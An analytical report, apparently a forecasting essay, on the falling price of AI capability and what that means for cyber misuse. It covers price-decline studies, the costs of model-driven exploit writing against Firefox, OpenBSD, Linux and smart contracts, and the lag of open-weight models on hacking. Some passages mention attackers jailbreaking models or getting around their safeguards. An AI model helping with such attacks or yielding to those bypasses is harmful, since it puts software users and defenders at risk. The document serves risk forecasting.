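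In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt separated two reasons why spending on a model might grow. The model might be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it might cost a larger share of what a human would cost for the same task. The first kind of growth can continue as long as models keep improving, but the second stops being worthwhile once the AI costs as much as the person. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but he illustrated this with invented data.

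The distinction is useful, but it doesn't refute Ord, because his hourly cost already allows for longer tasks. If the human costs $120 an hour, a model at $12 an hour costs 10% as much. The two disagree about whether this percentage has risen, so the quality of Ord's figures matters a great deal.

Ord's hourly costs may be too high for two reasons. First, the OpenAI models' costs in the chart he used were estimates based on o1, an expensive older model, and Ord himself warned that they might be several times too high. Second, the chart's horizontal axis shows the most a model could spend on any one task, but METR estimates a model's horizon from tasks of many lengths. Raising the limit might lengthen a model's horizon to two hours because it can now finish some four-hour tasks, even if its two-hour tasks cost far less than the limit. Dividing the limit by two hours would then overstate the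 hourly cost.

Individual runs give a better estimate, and METR publishes its run data. With tokens priced at public rates, successful runs near each model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. Successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones, so this figure is somewhat too low. Even if a failed run cost five times as much as a successful one, a buyer who retried until one succeeded would pay about 18% of the human cost on average, assuming the attempts were independent.

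AISI's hacking tests also suggest that AI costs much less than a person. In its March experiments, with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. With the same limit, one recent model has an 80% horizon of about four hours, and four hours of human work would cost $480 at Ord's rate. If that model's prices were similar to those in March, even the most expensive run would have cost less than an eighth as much as the person.

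These percentages depend on how long METR and AISI think a human would take. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's human completion times mostly come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and probably overstate how long an expert would need. If an experienced employee were five times faster, 3% would become 15%. METR also considers its horizons unreliable above 16 hours, so the data can't yet show whether the ratio stays low for tasks that take weeks.

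Some benchmarks give Ord more support. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast scores rose over time, with and without holding the cost of running the test constant. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The questions are the same every year, so the higher spending can't come from larger tasks and must be growth of Greenblatt's second kind. The effect was much smaller on a software benchmark and a mathematics one. The paper also found that the cost of running leading models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. However, rising costs are a problem only when they get close to what a human would cost, and the paper didn't compare them with what human experts would charge.

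Epoch AI's Denain objected to Ord on different grounds, arguing that the cost burden doesn't last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, almost nine times fewer, but each token cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, at the low end of Denain's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times.

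This evidence comes from a single pair of models on one benchmark, and Denain acknowledged that smaller, cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. He was also asking what a capability costs later, whereas Ord was asking what it costs when it first appears. Both can be right, since Ord expected a wait before such capabilities became affordable. If a capability first appeared at ten times the human cost, Denain's rates would bring it down to the human price in 12 to 17 months. That delay matters for a forecast of next year's risks but makes little difference to a forecast for 2035.

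The evidence favours Greenblatt for software and hacking tasks, and is more mixed for question-and-answer tests. To settle the matter, testers would need to run several generations of models on the same tasks with the same software, and record the cost of every run, including failures. They could then plot each model's cost at its own horizon, as a share of the human cost, against its release date. A line rising towards 100% would support Ord, and a flat line well below 100% would support Greenblatt. To test Denain's claim, they would have to rerun those tasks a year later on the cheapest models that could still do them, and add some new tasks that no model could have seen in training.

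### When the attacker can't hire a human

A company deciding whether to automate its research can hire people or run agents, so the cost of human labor is the right comparison for forecasting when AI research will speed up. The comparison is much less useful for forecasting misuse. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network can't openly hire a penetration tester at $60 an hour, because most experts would refuse, some would call the police, and the few who agreed would charge extra for the risk of prison. The attacker may also be unable to tell a real expert from a fraud or an undercover officer.

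For a lone attacker with no criminal contacts, s_H(x) may therefore be close to zero however large x is. Any model that makes real progress then beats the human at every budget, and the expenditure horizon has no limit. A model that costs ten times an expert's salary would be useless to an honest employer, but it could still be this attacker's cheapest way to do the job. If Ord is right about the cost of new capabilities, businesses would adopt them later, but some attackers would have no reason to wait.

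An intelligence agency, by contrast, already employs experts and can compare their salaries with the price of tokens. But it has a limited number of experts, and training more takes years. It might pay more for a model than for humans doing the same work if the model let it attack a hundred targets at once.

The human baseline for misuse should be what the attacker could achieve without the model. The internet-only group in AISI's virology study was a baseline of this kind. A capability curve for misuse would need separate baselines for people with different skills and contacts.

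## Price records: how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

An attacker who can't hire an expert and can't yet afford the best model may only have to wait for prices to fall. How long depends on how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper, and published estimates range from less than twofold to 32,000-fold a year. Most of the studies measure the spending needed to reach a fixed score, written earlier as s_A⁻¹(s̄), using the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Such a record can start only once some model has reached the score.

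### From a list of prices to a yearly rate

The estimate that Epoch AI published in March 2025 is now history, but it shows the method clearly. The researchers picked a benchmark and a score and sorted models by release date. They kept each model that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model that had done so. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4 scored 33%, and these were the models that matched it for less:

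| Date | Cheapest model at 33% or above | Price per million tokens | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line is log₁₀(price) = a − b·t, where t is time in years, so the fitted price falls by a factor of 10^b each year. It drops from $53.03 to $0.08 in 21 months, or about 40-fold a year. The actual first and last prices give about 27-fold a year. Nearly all of the actual drop had happened by May 2024. Over the next seven months, the cheapest price fell by one cent, while the fitted price fell almost ninefold.

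Epoch AI fitted 21 such lines, each to at least four prices, for several scores on each of six benchmarks. Prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest line, for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, uses four prices from within seven months. The price fell about 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, so the 900-fold figure extrapolates that pace to a full year. The slowest line, for a programming test, covers 18 months.

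### From price per token to price per task

These are prices per million tokens, averaged over three parts input to one part output. But a buyer pays for a whole task:

cost of a task = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

If token prices fall tenfold but models use four times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only 2.5-fold. Token prices can also rise without making a task more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost more than its predecessor's, but it used fewer of them, so its cost per coding task was about the same.

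Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its trends because they write much more than older models do. As a check, it calculated the full cost of running the benchmark for six of the trends and found similar declines. The largest gap was between 200-fold a year for the full cost and 400-fold for the token price. This supports using token prices for older models, but it may not hold for today's leading models, almost all of which reason at length.

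Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted one equation per benchmark:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit, ln[score/(1 − score)], stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main estimates use only efficient models, meaning those for which no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower cost.

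| Benchmark | Yearly fall, efficient models (90% interval) | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the price decline for a fixed capability as 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for the software benchmark comes from only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall. That benchmark resembles a long hacking task more than the other two do, so risk forecasters have the least evidence about the price trend they most need.

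They also tried to estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Costs for efficient open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 or 4.7 a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves roughly threefold a year for algorithms. That estimate applies only to the best developers, because it includes only efficient models. The average developer did much worse: across all open-weight models, the cost at a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware costs alone.

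*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of a given score had fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The accompanying summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives annual rates of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also reports that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 with a model it calls o3 (the date suggests the smaller o3-mini). Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold fall.

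A composite score doesn't settle the rate either. Ruiloba Portilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, and fitted a line to the cost of running it at each of several scores. The median fall was 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the lines with smaller standard errors produced an average of about 32,000-fold, but this dropped to 27-fold without the line for scores of 20 and above. That line was extremely steep because it included o1, which had a high token price and used many tokens. The weighted average depends too heavily on this one early model to be used in a forecast.

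CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from a neuroscience software company, used the same index. The price of one level of capability fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The company's general figure is much lower, about 30-fold over a year.

### An index for the whole market

Government statisticians usually measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. This method works badly for AI. Suppose one model stays at $2 per million tokens, and then a much better model is released at the same price. An index that follows each model separately records no change, even though $2 now buys more capability.

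Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index that allows for this. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. For the models with both, a regression related price to capability and month:

log(price) = α + β·capability + δ(month)

The month terms δ measure how the price of a fixed amount of capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price instead gave a fall of only 7% a year.

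The average list price rose by about 7% a year over the period, so the whole decline came from new models offering more capability for similar money. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall.

An earlier version of the paper reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year, but that estimate included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index fell sharply that month, though the median price change among models listed in both July and August was zero. Zhu concluded that the fall came from the change of source and ended the main analysis in July.

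Zhu also withdrew the earlier version's result on the price per completed task, because the data don't show whether that price fell. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to all earlier months, so the series can't show changes in how many tokens a model uses. The estimates for different periods range from a rise of 0.79 a year to a fall of 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data, so they can't test the 13-fold estimate.

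### Why the estimates disagree

Zhu's 0.51 converts to a 1.7-fold fall a year, which makes the gap between the studies easy to see:

| Source | What is priced | Models used | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest at each score, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | Efficient models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Index run | Cheapest at each score | 73-fold (27 or 32,000 if weighted) |
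| Roodman | Benchmark question | Cheapest at each score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens | All models with prices and scores | 1.7-fold |

Much of the gap probably comes from the age of the scores, since a study that mostly covers newly reached scores will find faster declines than one that mostly covers old ones. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of achieving a given score falls 66% per quarter (75-fold a year) when a model has just reached it, but 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. If the rate slows evenly in between, the cost drops about 350-fold over the two years, compared with more than 5,000-fold if the initial rate had continued. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

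The age of the capability level also helps explain why even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year. By then, 14 models already met that standard, so much of the early fall in price had presumably happened.

Tracking the lowest price so far also exaggerates declines, because the record can only fall. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, excluded price rises caused by cheap hosting companies no longer offering old models. That makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can still run it. But if a developer retires a closed model, the record keeps a price that is no longer available.

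Luck also lowers the record price. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at about three percentage points. Suppose ten cheap models all have a true score two points below the target, and their errors are independent and of that size. Each model then has about a 25% chance of passing, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The cheapest model that passes sets the record, even though none of the ten has the capability.

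Contaminated tests do more lasting damage, because repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. A small model that saw the questions in training can match a much stronger model's score at a tiny fraction of the price. Epoch AI warned about this in 2025. Epoch's 21 trend lines are also not fully independent, because Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model on nine of them. If Phi 4's scores overstate its ability, those nine estimates of how fast prices fall are too high.

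Zhu measured how much suspect benchmarks can affect the results. Ten benchmarks connect the scores of older and newer models, and Zhu could check nine for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years. Six showed such signs, which is consistent with contamination, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Dropping all six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under one treatment of measurement error, the yearly decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it fell from 0.51 to 0.34, a change small enough to be noise.

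A price index can change this much while the ranking of models stays the same because the index depends on how far apart the models are. The quality-adjusted price decline is roughly the gain in capability multiplied by the extra cost per unit of capability. Dropping the six benchmarks left the gain almost unchanged and halved the extra cost. Fixed-score studies have a related problem, because a cheap model needs only a few extra points to reach the fixed score.

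Finally, Zhu's index counts every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about sevenfold a year, or more than twentyfold when weighted by usage. This suggests that prices fall faster for the models people use most, though all 56 come from one marketplace and the figures may not apply elsewhere.

For misuse, the right measure is the cost per task of the cheapest model that works, since an attacker has no reason to pay the market average. This favours the estimates that cost falls 5- to 13-fold a year, and faster soon after a capability appears. For real attacks, these estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overfitting to public benchmarks raises a cheap model's score without helping it break into a network.

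### The best performance gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that any given score got cheaper to reach while the leading models got more expensive to run. They explain that if, for example, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record score costs ten times as much as the last record did. A year later, that score may be cheap, while a new record costs even more.

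The prices firms actually pay have followed a similar pattern. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price that American firms paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. The average price of Anthropic's tokens jumped when it launched Fable 5, as did OpenAI's when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, but both later fell.

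Ramp's average doesn't hold capability fixed, so part of the fall came from firms switching to simpler models. Between early August and September, leading models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45%. That shift alone would have lowered the average by only 15%, even if all other tokens had been free. Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's average price fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%, so price cuts, or switching within each group of models, must also have contributed to the fall.

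A shortage of computing power could widen the gap between leading and cheaper models. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, while smaller models keep improving and soon match today's best. A well-funded attacker would then pay more to get a new capability first, but an attacker with little money might wait no longer than before to get it.

### What list prices leave out

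A list price includes a profit margin or a loss. If a company keeps a share m of each dollar as margin, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

Cutting the margin m from 80% to zero makes the price five times lower without any technical progress, and the company can't repeat that cut without selling at a loss. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, also a factor of five. If the $0.0004 in Roodman and Bye's example is the price after the cut, then the cut turned a 145-fold fall into the 725-fold one. A reader of their summary asked how much flatter the curve would be if it included AI companies' losses, which investors cover. A subsidized price helps an attacker as much as an equally low price from a technical advance, but the subsidy can end.

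Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with open-weight models roughly indicates how much competition contributed to falling costs. Costs fell 1.2 times as fast for all efficient models as for open-weight ones on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. These ratios differ too much to support a general estimate of the effect of margins.

Discounts make the real price lower than the list price. Zhu mentions lower rates for large contracts, for work that can wait, and for cached text, which the model has processed before. Caching matters most for long agent runs, which reread the same material thousands of times. On SWE-bench Verified, cached tokens made up a large part of the cost, but Gundlach and colleagues had no past prices for these tokens, so they used current prices for every date. If cache discounts have grown, the true cost of long runs has fallen faster than their figures show.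 The list price can also be ambiguous, as one model in Zhu's data had three different prices at release.

Some attackers won't pay list price. Epoch AI found that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home pays for chips and electricity, and may pay more per token than a company that keeps its chips busy serving thousands of customers, but no company can monitor the work, raise the price or close the account. Someone who steals an account pays nothing per token and is limited only by how much they can use before the owner notices.

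A model's list price also doesn't apply to an attack that the model refuses to help with. The relevant record would track the price of using the cheapest model that can carry out the attack and will do so, either because it has no safeguards or because the attacker can bypass them. That price could fall suddenly when someone publishes a new jailbreak and rise when a company fixes one.

None of these studies directly measures the price of a dangerous capability. Their benchmarks cover science, mathematics, programming, games and general knowledge, and prices fall at such different rates across these subjects that the rate for hacking could easily lie outside the range. The closest thing to a price record for hacking comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, where the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That gives only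 two prices, and Epoch AI's method needs at least four. AISI could extend the record by running each new cheap model, including open-weight ones, on the same network and publishing the cost per success with failed runs included.

Even a good record of token prices might not help much in estimating the cost of a biology project, because laboratory trials can cost far more than the model's advice.

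## What attacks cost in practice and who can afford them

Since late 2025, several researchers have published what they paid for a model to find flaws in real software or to write an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software is supposed to prevent. Most of the totals fall between $1,000 and $20,000. They are a better guide to an attacker's budget than the price of a benchmark question, but they are hard to compare because some cover a whole search and others only the run that worked. All of them leave out human labour.

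### Published costs

Most of the figures come from Anthropic and its research fellows. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically, so a flaw can have a direct cash value. Anthropic measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described searches for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They also had the model write exploits for known flaws in Linux. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested whether models could attack Windows machines that hadn't yet installed the latest security updates.

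| Target and model | Cost of model use | Result | Failed runs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts, GPT-5 | $3,476 | 2 flaws, both exploited | Yes |
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | about $4,000 | 2 exploits | Yes |
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | under $20,000 | 1 serious flaw, several dozen other findings | Yes |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | about $10,000 | several flaws | Yes |
| Linux, Mythos Preview | under $1,000 and under $2,000 | 1 exploit each | No |
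| Windows, Mythos Preview | $15,700 | 8 exploits | Apparently |

At these prices, labour could easily be a significant part of an attack's cost. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up the two Linux exploits. Three days of one person's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,440, about as much as the model did. An attacker can skip the write-up, but someone still has to choose a target and set up the software. Someone also has to check the results, except for some kinds of flaw that a program can confirm almost perfectly.

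The smart-contract test had the smallest profit margin. In a simulation, GPT-5 made one attempt to exploit each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 per attempt. Finding a flaw cost $1,738 on average, and exploiting it brought in $1,847 in simulated revenue. The $109 profit would pay a penetration tester for less than two hours. The flaws were real, and four days after the model found one of them, an unknown attacker used it to take about $1,000.

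Xiao, Killian and colleagues also found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. They concluded that an attacker could now get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. Their conclusion holds only if failed runs became cheaper at the same rate. If each run cost the average, the two successful runs in the GPT-5 search made up less than 0.1% of the total cost, so making only those runs cheaper would have saved almost nothing.

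Irregular gives no dollar figures for GPT-6 Astra. Its cost comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out failed runs, human labour and the price of Astra's tokens, which cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's. On real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. If both models used the same number of tokens in total, Sol used about 2.5 times as many per solved challenge, so the token cost of each solved challenge was about the same for both.

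### How much the successful run leaves out

The search of OpenBSD shows how misleading the price of a successful run can be. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Carlini and colleagues paid for about a thousand runs, at an average of just under $20. With the cost-of-pass formula from the theory section, the expected cost of finding a flaw this serious is

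v = C / R = $20 ÷ (1/1,000) = $20,000

This is 400 times the price of the successful run, and it is a rough estimate because it rests on a single success. If the runs were independent, one success in a thousand would be compatible with a true success rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, and therefore with an expected cost between $3,600 and $800,000.

The right figure also depends on what the attacker wants. The same $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings. If 36 of them were equally useful, each of the 37 findings would cost about $540. An attacker who needed the most serious flaw would still have to pay for the whole search, so the lower figure applies only to one who would settle for any flaw.

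Leaving out failures matters much less when the success rate is high. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40 Linux flaws it attempted. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, including them would less than double the cost per exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) reports an intermediate case. Heelan's successful run with GPT-5.2 cost about $50, but he was running four agents in parallel and put the true cost closer to $150.

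Published times can have the same problem. Mythos Preview used 18 of 21 Windows flaws to trigger crashes within six hours, for about $2,200. But Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave the model three attempts at each flaw and plotted the fastest success. An attacker who made one attempt at a time might wait much longer.

### Obstacles other than price

Criminal groups and many individuals can afford a few thousand dollars, so once a model can write a given exploit, the price of tokens often won't stop them. Access may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but the launch version refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. Researchers often test these models with the safeguards switched off, so the cost of a test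 run doesn't include the cost of getting around the safeguards.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that real attackers may get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable. Reliability matters less in a laboratory, where an exploit that works half the time can still count as a success.

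Test conditions also often make attacks easier. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences. The two Linux exploits need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

An exploit for a flaw with a published fix also loses value as people install the fix. Microsoft's automatic update system for organisations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. An attacker who finishes after that has far fewer targets. A cheap model that takes a month is therefore less useful for these attacks than an expensive one that takes a day, although medical devices and industrial equipment can go without updates for much longer.

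Finally, the attacker has to gain something from the attack. Smart contracts are unusual because breaking in and stealing the money can be a single step, but even there the rewards are very uneven. In a separate test on contracts that real attackers had already robbed, models succeeded on 19 of the most recent ones, and two of those accounted for 92% of the money stolen in simulation. A typical success may barely cover the cost of the search, while a rare one pays for hundreds of failures.

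### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't monitor the model's use, ban users or withdraw it. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability can therefore be used to estimate roughly when a capability will be available without these controls.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking range from about four to seven months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones, AISI's long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry,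 2026) compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined index of hacking ability.

The lag on general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. A forecaster who applied the 93-day lag to hacking would probably expect open-weight models to catch up sooner than they will.

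AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, shortly before its weights became public. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

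The joint assessment gives no lag in months, and the gap differs greatly between two of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit, so on that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. On a set of 41 browser flaws, however, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20. Nobody could measure a lag for that ability in July, because no open-weight model in the comparison had it.

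A lag measures how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached, so it doesn't show when open models will match today's best closed models. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Why the lag may matter more than the leading model's price

An attacker has to wait for a capable model that will cooperate, and also for a price within budget. The earliest date of misuse is therefore

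t_misuse = max(t_access, t_afford)

where t_access is when the attacker can get such a model and t_afford is when a success becomes affordable. Suppose an exploit costs $2,000 with the leading closed model and the attacker has $5,000. The attacker can already afford it, so a price cut changes nothing. If the safeguards hold, the attack has to wait about six months for an open-weight model.

If the exploit instead costs $2 million and prices fall tenfold a year, which is within the range of the price studies, the cost will take about 2.6 years to fall to $5,000. Open-weight models will probably have caught up long before then, so the date when attackers can afford the exploit will depend on price. The published costs of vulnerability work are much closer to the $2,000 case. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the open-weight lag for this kind of attack, but still track price for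 attacks that need thousands of long runs.

An open-weight release can also reduce the price. AISI compared two pairs of models at their developers' advertised prices, counting only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability on short tasks, cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may have been different. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older, so its low price on short tasks doesn't extend to long attacks.

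GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has since done some of this work on Firefox, a widely used browser. For *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox versions at roughly $1,000 each, in what Epoch AI describes as a controlled test. An attacker who can afford that would gain little from a cheaper closed model that refused the task.

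Uren (2026) argued on the website Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos Preview moot. That was premature, since a month later Kimi K3 still couldn't do what Mythos Preview could with browser flaws. A few months' delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws. But it doesn't protect against attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards or use someone else's access, or against a government with its own leading model.

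### Does falling cost explain the rise in attacks?

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

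In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

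Lower costs could well have contributed. Prices had been falling for years before September, but a gradual fall can still cause a sudden rise in attacks. If many possible attacks were close to breaking even, a modest price cut could have made a large number of them profitable at once. In the smart-contract test, a 10% higher cost would have turned the average profit of $109 per flaw into a loss, while halving the cost would have raised the profit to $978.

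However, the cost of a success also falls when models succeed more often, and success rates have recently risen enormously. Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, at about $2,000 per exploit. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If the number of attempts was similar and each cost five times as much, the cost per exploit would still have fallen to about $110. Token prices could not plausibly fall enough in a few months to have the same effect. The attackers in the NCSC's account were mostly using weaker models than Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on earlier open-weight models and appeared in August, just before the rise began. Its release gave attackers more ability, a low price and freedom from monitoring at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

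Better tools probably helped too. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the jump in bugs Mozilla found to more capable models and to much better methods for directing them and filtering their output. Attackers can make the same improvements to their methods without any change in the model or its price. They may also need less skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

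The resold access complicates matters further, because a fall in its price could increase attacks without showing up in any record of official prices.

Some of the apparent rise could also come from closer attention. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people named "Black October". Defenders now use AI to look for flaws, so disclosures can rise without any more attacks. But disclosures can also help attackers, because each published fix can show them where the flaw was. Investigators who expect to find AI agents may also recognise them more often in attacks they would once have attributed to ordinary automated tools.

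Reports of attacks don't contain enough information to separate these causes. They rarely state how many attempts failed, how much the attackers spent or whether they could have succeeded without AI. They also omit attacks that nobody noticed, which may include the most skilful ones. Records from companies that host open-weight models, or from servers that police seize, would be more useful if they showed the model, the number of tokens and the outcome of each attempt. Investigators could then check whether attacks using a model increased after a hosting company cut the price of that model without changing it. An increase soon after the cut, with no new release or tool to explain it, would be good evidence that the price had been limiting attacks.

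## How well capability curves have forecast so far

Over the past year, a forecaster with capability curves would have judged existing models, and how fast the best ones were improving, better than a forecaster with only single scores. But even with the curves, the forecaster would have had little warning of the year's largest jumps. The best evidence comes from hacking, because several groups have tracked time horizons on hacking tasks and AISI has measured them at more than one token budget.

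### The record at small budgets

Peters (2025) made an early estimate in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, testing models released over five years on five sets of hacking tasks. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every five months, reaching six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

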